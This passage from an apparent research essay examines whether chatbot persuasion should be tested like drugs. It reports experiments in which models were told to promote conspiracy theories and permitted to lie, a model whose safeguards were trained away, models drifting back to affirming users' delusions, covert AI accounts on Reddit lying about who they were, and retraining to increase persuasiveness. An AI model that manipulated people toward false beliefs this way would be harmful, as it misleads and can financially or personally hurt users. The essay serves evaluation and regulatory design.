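The comparison between the second and third experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. The people in the third were on average eleven years younger, and the team had not registered that experiment separately. But refutation worked about equally well in both experiments, which suggests that the third group was not simply harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues also found no reliable link between age and how much people changed their minds. The instruction probably explains most of the difference between the two experiments.

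The table omits OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which received the same permission to lie as the other three models in the fourth experiment. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and declined in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14.0 points (10.6 to 17.4) among the people it was supposed to convince, and 3.6% of its claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, though the other three companies had not done so.

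The fourth experiment gives some support to automated testing. The researchers used an automated judge, based on FAR.AI's test, to decide whether each model had tried to persuade. Claude tried most often, followed by Grok, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and the increases in people's belief ranked the same way. With four models and overlapping intervals, this could be chance. The share of false claims would have been a poor guide to persuasion, since Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini but changed people's beliefs at least as much.

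People were more careful about sharing a theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbots argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for one, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was quite statistically significant.

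All the participants who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory then got a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the first chatbot. For the participant with the theory about aircraft, it fell from 99 to 10.

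This suggests that researchers running a human trial can undo the harm before people go home. It is weaker evidence about protection in ordinary life, because the second chatbot started within minutes and had the full transcript and the first chatbot's secret instructions, which no fact-checker would have. The researchers also took the final rating straight afterwards, so the beliefs may have returned later.

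Safeguards can also fail. The first experiment used a model whose safeguards the researchers had trained away, and anyone able to retrain a model could try the same. An instruction may also become less effective as a conversation goes on. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had models talk to simulated users with delusions and told the models to "be honest" at the fourth turn. The models pushed back, but within a few turns they were agreeing with the user again. Luthra's samples were small, and most of the tests used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Still, participants in the conspiracy experiments sent only four or five messages on average, and the accuracy instruction was there from the start, so the experiments didn't test whether it would keep working in a long conversation.

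OpenAI moved towards relying on safeguards in 2025, when it took persuasion off the list of dangerous capabilities that it tracks.

### Getting anyone to listen

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots are persuasive. He describes a study in which 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 different models. Their attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and conversation worked 41% to 52% better than a single written message. But the researchers had paid these people to talk to the models, and Simon thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them.

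He quotes an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, against $100 with traditional campaigning. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to reach people, which limits the saving. With $1 million, it could persuade 10,000 voters by traditional methods or between 13,000 and 21,000 with chatbots. The additional voters might decide a close race, but chatbots would hardly give the campaign a new kind of power.

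In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further. He reasons that if anyone can buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he can't find them. His most useful evidence comes from a campaign in the November 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites a similarly low figure from a Science news feature, in which 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

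A response rate that low shrinks even a large effect:

average effect on everyone contacted = share who reply × average effect on those who reply

If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply, and the chatbot moves each of them by the full 10 points seen in the laboratory, the average movement across all 100,000 is 0.17 points. This average is the *intention-to-treat effect*, which includes people who never received the treatment. Laboratory studies of persuasion report something much closer to the effect on those who reply, because nearly all their participants have the conversation. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because the volunteers have offered their attention and may not hold their views very strongly.

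The rest of his evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. They also finished about four points below their polling in key races, whereas a late swing produced by AI should have helped them. But without a control group, nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements, and a small gain could easily be hidden by everything else that moves voters. The laboratory studies also found that AI's advantage lay in conversation, which these advertisements didn't involve.

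Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, these are only operations that OpenAI caught, and the operations that get noticed may well be the clumsy ones.

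Linch agrees with Tadepalli, though with less certainty, and describes a case that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o did better there than about 98% of users, but better than only about 78% when OpenAI paid raters to judge its arguments in a similar exercise. The two figures measure different things, since the raters judged quality while the Reddit users said whether they had changed their minds. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. An ethical trial can't let a chatbot do that, so laboratory results could be too low as well as too high.

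The Reddit case fits Simon's argument. The users had come looking for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention, and millions of people do much the same when they ask a chatbot about their health or money. Ruth, with her £10,000, went to the investment site and asked, rather than answering an unwanted text message. A campaign's response rate does not measure how much influence a chatbot has over people who already consult it every day, and a developer's release decision affects these people most directly. Tadepalli limits his case to political and social media persuasion, and allows that an AI in charge of a platform could manipulate what it recommends.

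Future AIs may also get people's attention more easily. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a future AI could influence a person's friends and allies and nearly everything he reads, so that he might be unable to avoid its influence even if he tried. This prediction concerns much more powerful systems, so a low response rate in 2026 can't refute it.

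### What would prove either side right

People who want to rely mainly on automated tests would have to show that the tests predict how models affect people. A developer could run MakeMePay on ten models, repeat it with volunteers as the targets, and see whether the models rank the same. The most capable models would matter most, because those are the ones companies are about to release. The tests would also have to catch manipulation that nobody asked for, whereas MakeMePay and MakeMeSay instruct the model to manipulate. As for safeguards, a model's refusals would have to hold up through long conversations and determined attempts to get around them. Some human testing would be needed even to establish that the rest could be dropped, since it took a trial with 818 people to find out how much a simple instruction to be accurate could do.

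Simon and Tadepalli would need evidence from places where people seek out the chatbot, such as a companion app or a financial adviser's website. They would have to show, in a study large enough to detect a big effect, that the average effect there is small and that a few heavy users aren't seriously harmed. If people begin to hand more of their reading and decisions to AI, that evidence will be out of date and somebody will have to measure the exposure again.

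## The case that the comparison with drugs misleads

Both rival proposals would still need some human trials. A more basic criticism is that chatbots differ from drugs in ways that would make the results hard to interpret, however many people took part. Carpenter and Ezell identified four ways in which frontier AI (the most capable models) fits drug-style approval badly. Regulators struggle to define the product, nobody can attach reliable probabilities to its harms, the harms may spread, and many companies help build and run it. They were writing about AI in general, and these difficulties take a particular form when the danger is persuasion.

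### The product keeps changing

A drug's chemistry stays the same after its trial, but a chatbot's behavior may change. The developer can retrain it, a bank that licenses it can add a system prompt (standing instructions given to the chatbot before any customer arrives), and either can turn on memory or web search. Within months, customers may be using a chatbot very different from the one volunteers used in the trial.

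*Data over dialogue* (2025) discusses this "update problem" in medicine. A regulator can approve only the version the company tested, or it can approve a system that keeps changing and accept that new risks may develop later. The choice is harder because AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*.

Lyons (2026) goes further in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, arguing that a drug's risks are measurable, while a language model faces a nearly infinite range of inputs, so its failures are "unknown unknowns" and a government certificate would give false security. But a trial doesn't need to cover every possible input. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which also warns that AI systems are less stable than drugs, points out that pharmacologists can show that a drug works without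 fully knowing how. Researchers can likewise measure the average effect of the conversations that people actually have, though they will miss rare and peculiar ones, as drug trials miss rare side effects. Lyons's own example also shows the value of testing before release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model because its own tests had shown that the model could exploit security holes. Lyons objects mainly to making such tests compulsory.

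The simplest remedy is to lock the version. The developer tests a complete package of model, system prompt, memory and tools, and keeps a frozen copy. But testing every package separately would require too many people to be practical. Two models, each with or without memory, with or without web search, and with neutral or sales-oriented instructions, make 16 packages. At 600 people per package, testing them all would take 9,600 people.

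A factorial design needs far fewer people than separate trials of each feature. Researchers randomly assign each of 1,200 people to one setting of every feature, so that 600 use a system with memory and 600 use one without, and the same 1,200 also divide evenly by model, search and instructions. Each comparison is then about as precise as a separate trial with 600 people on each side. The design is weaker at measuring how features combine. Testing whether memory matters more under sales instructions means comparing two differences, which doubles the margin of error, so measuring this equally well would take four times as many people.

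The *bridging study* is a medical precedent for testing updates. The European Medicines Agency's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998) explains how a company can take a medicine to a new region without repeating every trial. The company runs a smaller study there to check whether the original results still apply, and one successful trial is usually enough. If people in the new region need a different dose to get the same result, the company can often adjust the dose and keep the rest of the evidence. If the study doesn't confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company runs more trials.

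A developer could bridge between versions in the same way. Suppose version 1 has passed every stage and version 2 arrives four months later. The developer runs one short trial of both versions, with 600 people assigned to each. If version 2's effect exceeds version 1's by no more than an agreed margin, the long trial's results carry over to version 2. Otherwise the developer repeats the long trial. Carrying the results over assumes that versions with similar effects on the day also have similar effects after six weeks.

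Trials should always compare each new version with version 1. If the rule lets each version be 0.1 SD more persuasive than the last, ten updates could add a full SD without any of them failing. The worked protocol has this weakness, because it compares each new model with the current one.

The US regulator can also approve foreseeable changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can include in its application a plan that describes the changes it expects, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their impact may be. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that other modifications still require a new submission. According to *Regulating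 radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), a plan can cover retraining or compatibility with new equipment, but not new risks or a new purpose. A chatbot developer's plan might therefore cover a cheaper version of a homework helper, but relaunching the helper as a companion would need a new trial.

Medicines change after approval too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes how European and British regulators require companies to get approval for major changes to a medicine but only to notify them of minor ones. It suggests a similar system for companies that modify someone else's model.

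Nobody knows yet how well change plans will work for chatbots. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. That August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to test such devices before and after release. In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the agency may accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

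*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the FDA's plans don't specify what evidence an update would need if developers used a language model as a judge to choose it from several candidates. A chatbot trained to satisfy a judge might learn to avoid the phrases that the judge counts as manipulative and keep using manipulative phrases that the judge misses. Running the same automated test again would not reveal this, but a bridging study with people might.

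### Someone strengthens the model after the trial

After a company tests and releases a polite chatbot, a fraudster can give it new instructions. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the fraudster can also retrain it. *Certified Safe* argues for recall powers over AI, citing the US aviation regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024. Regulators can also pull a medicine from pharmacies, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

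Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how much retraining can add. They use a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a fund suits 30% of savers, and each saver will buy it if she thinks there is at least an even chance that it suits her. An adviser who recommends it only to the right people sells it to 30%. If he also recommends it to three in seven of the others, he sells it to 60%, because a saver who gets the recommendation still has an even chance:

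chance that the fund suits her = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The savers may know exactly how the adviser chooses and still buy. Half of them end up with the wrong fund.

Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on about 2,700 persuasion tasks with another language model as the listener. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depended on how far the listener moved towards the desired position on a 7-point scale. The table gives the average movement over three rounds of messages for two training methods.

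| Model playing the listener | Before training | After training, method 1 | After training, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the training partner | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's effect on its training partner, and part of the gain carried over to listeners not used in training. The trained model still scored far below DeepSeek-R1, a leading model of early 2025, which moved the same partner by 1.27 points, and slightly below an untrained model with 8 billion parameters, which moved it by 0.42. The choice of listener mattered more than the training, since even the untrained model moved Mistral six times as far as Llama. Cheng and You tested persuasion only on other models, and their 45 human participants judged whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable. Gausen's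 finding that extra training can make small open models as persuasive as the leading ones is better evidence for this objection, because her team tested persuasion on people.

Drug regulators also have to consider what people will do with a product after approval. When early results suggest that people might abuse a drug, the company will probably have to run a *human abuse potential study*, which the FDA described in guidance from 2017. The volunteers are experienced recreational drug users who aren't dependent. They take a placebo, a known drug of abuse, and at least three doses of the new drug, usually including one that is two or three times the highest dose a doctor would prescribe. After each, they rate how much they like it on a scale from 0 to 100.

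The known drug of abuse is a *positive control*, and it tests the study itself. If the volunteers don't like it more than the placebo, the study could not have detected a problem, and a reassuring result for the new drug means nothing. The statisticians also start from an unusual presumption. In a trial of whether a drug works, they assume that it does nothing until the data show otherwise. In an abuse study, they assume that the new drug is as open to abuse as the positive control, and the company has to show that:

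average response to the positive control − average response to the new drug > a margin fixed in advance

A persuasion trial could include a similar arm, in which experts make the model as manipulative as they can by rewriting its instructions and, if the developer plans to publish the weights, retraining it. The positive control could be an older model known to be persuasive. Suppose the older model moves beliefs by 12 points and the modified new model moves them by 6, with 600 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 25 points. By the FDA's statistical standard, the true gap is at least 3.6 points, so the new model passes if the required margin is 3. A smaller trial would make it harder to pass, as in stage 2 of the worked protocol.

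Akbulut and colleagues have already run something close to this. Their nine studies, with 10,101 people, included a version of the chatbot they explicitly told to manipulate. In at least one condition, they also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive people, a restriction a fraudster would be unlikely to keep.

The design of drug abuse studies doesn't transfer perfectly to persuasion trials. In a drug study, each volunteer takes every drug in turn, after waiting for the last one to leave the body. An argument may stay in someone's mind permanently, so a persuasion trial needs a separate group for each version and therefore more people. Researchers would also need skilled operators to prepare the model as well as ordinary people to test it on, because a fraudster uses a model on somebody else, whereas people who abuse drugs usually take the drugs themselves.

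A model that does badly in a trial need not be banned. The FDA uses abuse studies to write warning labels and to help decide whether a drug should become a controlled substance. Similarly, a developer could keep a risky model on its own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and block users, instead of publishing the weights. If the developer does publish them, other people may later find ways to do more with the model than experts could during the trial.

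### The ability that harms also helps

A chatbot that can persuade people to abandon a conspiracy theory can probably also persuade them to adopt one. Costello and colleagues found effects of about the same size in both directions when the chatbot was allowed to lie. A rule that limits only persuasive effect, like the one in stage 2 of the worked protocol, would therefore classify a more effective vaccine adviser as more dangerous.

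Medicine has a milder version of this problem. The FDA tells companies to interpret possible signs of abuse in light of what the drug is for, so raised mood from an antidepressant or sleepiness from a sleeping pill isn't a warning by itself. Researchers could judge a stop-smoking chatbot the same way. They would expect it to change people's minds about cigarettes but worry if it also changed their minds about a brand of vitamins.

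A chatbot that people use for many purposes is harder to test against its maker's claims. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* observes that makers of general-purpose systems are less likely to make claims specific enough to test.

Researchers can also measure movement towards true claims and towards false claims separately. Suppose that, depending on its instructions, model A moves people 8 points towards true claims or 8 points towards false ones, while model B moves them 10 points towards true claims or 3 towards false ones. A limit of 9 points on movement in either direction would block B and release A, although B is the better product. A limit of 5 points on movement towards false claims would block A and release B. The accuracy instruction in Costello's third experiment suggests that developers can deliberately make a model more persuasive for true claims than for false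 ones.

The AI Now Institute argues that regulators need evidence of AI's benefits as well as its harms to weigh one against the other. Weighing them would still be difficult, because correcting ten people's beliefs doesn't make up for one person losing her savings. Researchers also can't sort persuasion into true and false when the conversation is about something like whether to have children.

### Effects pass from one person to another

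Suppose researchers give half the adults in a village a chatbot that argues against a new bypass, and give the other half one that chats about the weather. The first group ends up 10 points more opposed to the bypass than before. The second group ends up 4 points more opposed, because the villagers talk to each other. The researchers report the difference of 6 points, which leaves out the 4 points that talk added to both groups. If the whole village had the persuasive chatbot, twice as many persuaded people would be talking. Talk might then add 8 points instead of 4, for a total of 14, more than double the reported effect.

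Randomised trials normally rest on the assumption that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Statisticians call this *no interference*. It is safe for blood pressure tablets, since one patient's tablet does nothing to another patient's arteries. It lets researchers treat a person's outcome as depending only on her own assignment:

outcome for person *i* = Y*ᵢ*(her own treatment)

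When people influence each other, it depends on everyone's:

outcome for person *i* = Y*ᵢ*(treatment of person 1, person 2, …, person *n*)

The chatbot's effect then has no single value, because it varies with how many other people use the chatbot and who they are.

Randomising whole groups partly solves this problem. Researchers could give the persuasive chatbot to everyone in some villages and to nobody in others, so that a comparison between villages includes the effect of residents talking to one another. They could also give it to a quarter of the adults in some villages and three-quarters in others, to see how the effect changes with the share of adults who use it.

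The price is a much larger trial. People in the same village tend to resemble each other, so each additional villager provides less new information:

effective number of people = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups rather than within them. If 6,000 people live in 60 villages of 100, they provide about as much information as 2,000 unconnected people when *ρ* is 0.02, and about as much as 1,000 when *ρ* is 0.05.

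The method also needs groups that have little contact with one another, but people who argue online mix across groups. Some harms appear only when very many people act together. If a chatbot persuades 600 volunteers around the country that a bank is about to fail, they move their savings with little effect on the bank, but if it persuades a million users in the same week, the bank may fail and customers who never used the chatbot may lose money too. Researchers would need several whole societies to test for such harms. A developer could release the model in one country before another, but countries are few and differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

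Drug trials miss similar harms. Overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can kill people who never took the drug, and an ordinary antibiotic trial doesn't measure this. Doctors rely on surveillance and restrained prescribing instead. For general-purpose models, the AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* suggests looking at financial regulation, because it deals with risks to a whole system.

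### People disagree about which changes of mind are harmful

Almost everyone agrees that a stroke is bad, but people can disagree about whether a change in someone's beliefs is. If a woman talks to a chatbot for six weeks, then leaves her church and votes for a different party, her sister might say the chatbot manipulated her, while her best friend says she has finally started thinking for herself. A trial can measure both changes accurately without showing whether she was better off before. The AI Now Institute similarly says that drug regulators have a comparatively simple task because they can judge whether a drug works by an agreed endpoint.

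But the institute adds that the FDA's history is full of disputes about how to measure a drug's effects and what should count as evidence. Researchers can also start with outcomes that hardly anyone defends, such as losing money to a fraud or believing something false about the safe dose of a painkiller. Or they can use the participants' own standards, by asking them beforehand what they want, then later telling them exactly what the chatbot was trying to do and asking whether they stand by their decisions. Ruth wanted her money in three years to pay for a roof, so she could say whether the chatbot had helped. This method can fail, because someone the chatbot has manipulated very well may be content with the result.

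Counting manipulative tactics avoids the problem of direction, because an invented deadline is manipulative whether it is used to sell a good fund or a bad one. But the count measures only process harm, the harm from the manipulation itself, and not harm from what people are persuaded to do.

None of these methods determines which political or religious changes are harmful. A regulator who tried to decide would be taking sides, and in the United States could also end up in court. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) compares judging which AI output is "safe" or "accurate" to judging social media posts, where attempts to regulate platforms have faced First Amendment challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues, however, that an approval scheme would have enough procedural safeguards even if the Constitution protects a model's output, and that Congress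 could leave flexible rules to an agency. Congress would have to delegate that power clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees one advantage in an FDA-style process over the White House's ad hoc decisions about AI models, which is that regulators would have to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Such grounds exist for judging fraud and painkillers, but it is hard to see what they would be for judging an AI that persuades someone to change religion.

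### What a better design can repair

Carpenter and Ezell expected better testing methods to overcome some of the difficulties they described. For persuasion, the division is roughly this:

| Objection | What a better trial can do | What no trial can do |
|---|---|---|
| The product changes | Lock the version, vary several features at once, bridge to each update | Cover changes that nobody reports |
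| Others strengthen it | Test a deliberately strengthened version before release | Recall published weights or foresee every later method |
| The same ability helps | Measure movement towards true and false claims separately | Decide how much benefit to some people justifies harm to others |
| Effects spread | Randomise villages, schools or workplaces | Provide a second society for comparison |
| People dispute the harm | Use agreed losses, participants' own goals and manipulative tactics | Say which political or religious opinions are harmful |

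The right-hand column matters more for some products than for others. An investment chatbot has a stated purpose and its customers can measure their losses, so a regulator could learn most of what it would want to know from a trial. Trials are much less suited to a general-purpose chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult about politics, religion and their marriages, and would leave more to monitoring and political judgement.

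## Dose-finding: what can be raised step by step

An investment chatbot may be one of the easier kinds to test, but its developer still has to decide how much of it to give each volunteer. A drug's dose can be measured in milligrams, but a chatbot's dose has no single unit. The developer can lengthen the conversations, include more facts, train the model to persuade, or make it friendlier, and these changes have very different effects on people.

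### How phase I finds a dose

Most cancer researchers have used the *3+3 rule*, which Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace to a pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. A survey they cite found it in 97% of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008. The rule counts dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects serious enough to disrupt a patient's normal activities and need treatment. Three patients take the starting dose, and the next step depends on how many of them suffer a toxicity:

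- If none does, three new patients take the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up if none of the extra three suffers a toxicity, and otherwise it stops.
- If two or three do, the trial stops.

Researchers usually then name the dose below the last one as the *maximum tolerated dose*.

A doctor can run this rule without a statistician, but three patients provide very little information. If one of the three suffers a toxicity, the 95% interval for the true risk runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. When the true risk at a dose is *p*, the chance of moving up is:

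(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

A dose that harms half of all patients therefore passes 17% of the time.

The *continual reassessment method* makes better use of the same patients. As Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) explain in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, researchers first choose the risk they will accept, often between 20% and 35%. They also guess the risk at each dose. One number, *a*, then corrects all the guesses together:

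estimated risk at a dose = (guessed risk)*ᵃ*

If *a* is 1, the researchers' guesses were right. Every dose is riskier than they thought if *a* is below 1, and safer if it is above 1.

For example, a team guesses risks of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40% for four doses and aims for 25%. One of six patients at the second dose has a toxic reaction. The value of *a* that fits this result is about 0.85, which changes the estimates to 8%, 17%, 31% and 46%. A team that picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to 25% would move up to the third dose, while a team that never goes above the target would stay at the second. In the common Bayesian version, researchers also state how confident they are in their guesses, so six patients would usually change the estimates less.

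Some dose-finding designs use every patient's result to update the estimate for every dose. Jaki and colleagues report that designs of this general kind gave 55% of patients the best dose, compared with 35% under the 3+3 rule.

Researchers also want to know how a drug's benefit grows with the dose. They often use this curve, which *Model‐Based Network Meta‐Analysis* describes:

E(*d*) = E₀ + Emax · *d* / (ED₅₀ + *d*)

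E(*d*) is the effect at dose *d*. E₀ is the effect of a placebo, Emax is the most that the drug can add, and ED₅₀ is the dose that adds half of that. Suppose that, for the blood pressure tablet described at the start, the placebo lowers pressure by 6 points, the drug can add at most 10, and 10 milligrams adds half of that. Then 10 milligrams lowers pressure by 11 points, 40 milligrams by 14 and 80 milligrams by 14.9. Doubling the dose from 40 to 80 milligrams adds less than a point of benefit, while the side effects may keep growing.

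Researchers who use the 3+3 rule or continual reassessment assume that a higher dose is never safer than a lower one. If they then choose the highest tolerable dose, they also assume that it works best. *Is more better?* (Brock, Homer and colleagues, 2021) checked both assumptions against the results in 115 papers on cancer drugs. Harm usually rose with dose, but there was very little evidence that benefit did. In a large trial of pembrolizumab, for instance, patients on 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight survived about as long as patients on 10.

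The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) advises companies not to rely on the maximum tolerated dose for modern cancer drugs. It recommends testing several doses at the same time, with each patient randomly assigned to one of them and toxicity limits set in advance.

### What researchers can turn up in a chatbot

The FDA uses "dose" for the quantity of a drug and "dosage" for the quantity together with the schedule. For a chatbot, a schedule such as ten minutes every weekday is fairly easy to define. The quantity is harder to define because it has to be something that researchers can set in steps and that the participant can't easily change.

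Researchers can't set the length of a conversation as a dose unless they force people to stay. Someone who exchanges ten messages with a chatbot may have stayed because she was already starting to agree with it. Researchers can randomly assign a maximum length, but they can't make people pay attention until they reach it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of other candidates and the largest of the trials that Gausen described. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared these people with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.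 They also used language models to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and the models' accuracy scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect on the 100-point scale, and how the share of accurate claims changed.

| What the researchers changed | Added persuasion | Change in accurate claims |
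|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) | |
| Ten times the computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 | Higher, where later training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 | Down 12.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
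| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly chance | Up 4.9 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 | Down 16 points for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | |

Personalisation would make a poor dose because increasing it had so little effect. The researchers gave models the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine facts such as age and political party, but no method of personalising added as much as one point. A company with years of someone's messages might do better, but the researchers didn't test that.

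Persuasive training looks more promising. The method in the fourth row generates at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sends the one predicted to persuade best. A tester could raise the number of candidates step by step, from one to twenty, although the researchers did not test it this way. The same setting has different effects in different models. It raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, but added only 0.6 on average to commercial models. A tester would therefore have to find the dose again for each model.

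Information is the strongest candidate for a dose that can be raised step by step. The instruction to use facts and evidence was more persuasive than seven alternatives, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized only the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

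More information also brought more errors. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Those conversations contained 22.1 claims, compared with 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose roughly sevenfold, from about one to between six and seven, while persuasion rose by 69%.

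The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model trying to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, limiting the number of claims a model makes would reduce both persuasion and error. In the study by Costello's team, by contrast, an instruction to be accurate weakened the model's case for conspiracy theories. Accurate arguments are presumably easier to find for a tax policy than for the chemtrails conspiracy theory.

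### Slowing the AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing information as a dose in their later study of AI and expert persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows effects from the experiments on political attitudes, again in points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

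| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
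| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written instead. It may have helped a little, but the estimated gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, each delayed by 92 seconds. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the estimated difference in persuasion between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's conversations had nearly as many turns as before (6.4 against 6.5), so the number of turns could not explain the lost persuasion. But its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation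 to 12. Listeners said they had learned less and that its arguments were weaker, and they also found it more human.

This makes message length a practical dose, because a developer can cap it, the user can't easily override the cap, and the cap made a measurable difference. The dose was still hard to administer. The models kept missing their word limit, so the researchers reset it every day to bring the average length back to the debaters' level.

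Testing only two levels also can't show the shape of the dose-response curve. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, which is less than the 0.30 in the earlier study. The effect may flatten out, as on the Emax curve, but the two studies used different models and issues. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. The number of claims can't fully explain the results either, because the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and still tied with the slowed AI. A proper dose study would randomly assign people to limits of perhaps 50, 100, 200 and 300 words, with the same delay for all.

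Any such curve might hold only for opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that filling messages with information was less effective at getting people to take political action. A developer that limits how many facts its AI gives may therefore have less control over users' actions than over their beliefs.

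How long the effect lasts matters for the schedule. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later one, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half. Doctors know that a patient who takes a second tablet before the first has worn off will build up a higher level of the drug. If a monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the total survives until the next one, repeated conversations would level off at:

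10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

Persuasion may not accumulate like this, since a listener can get bored or hear the same argument twice. Over eight weeks of use, more exposure did not increase the effect.

### Turning up warmth inside the model

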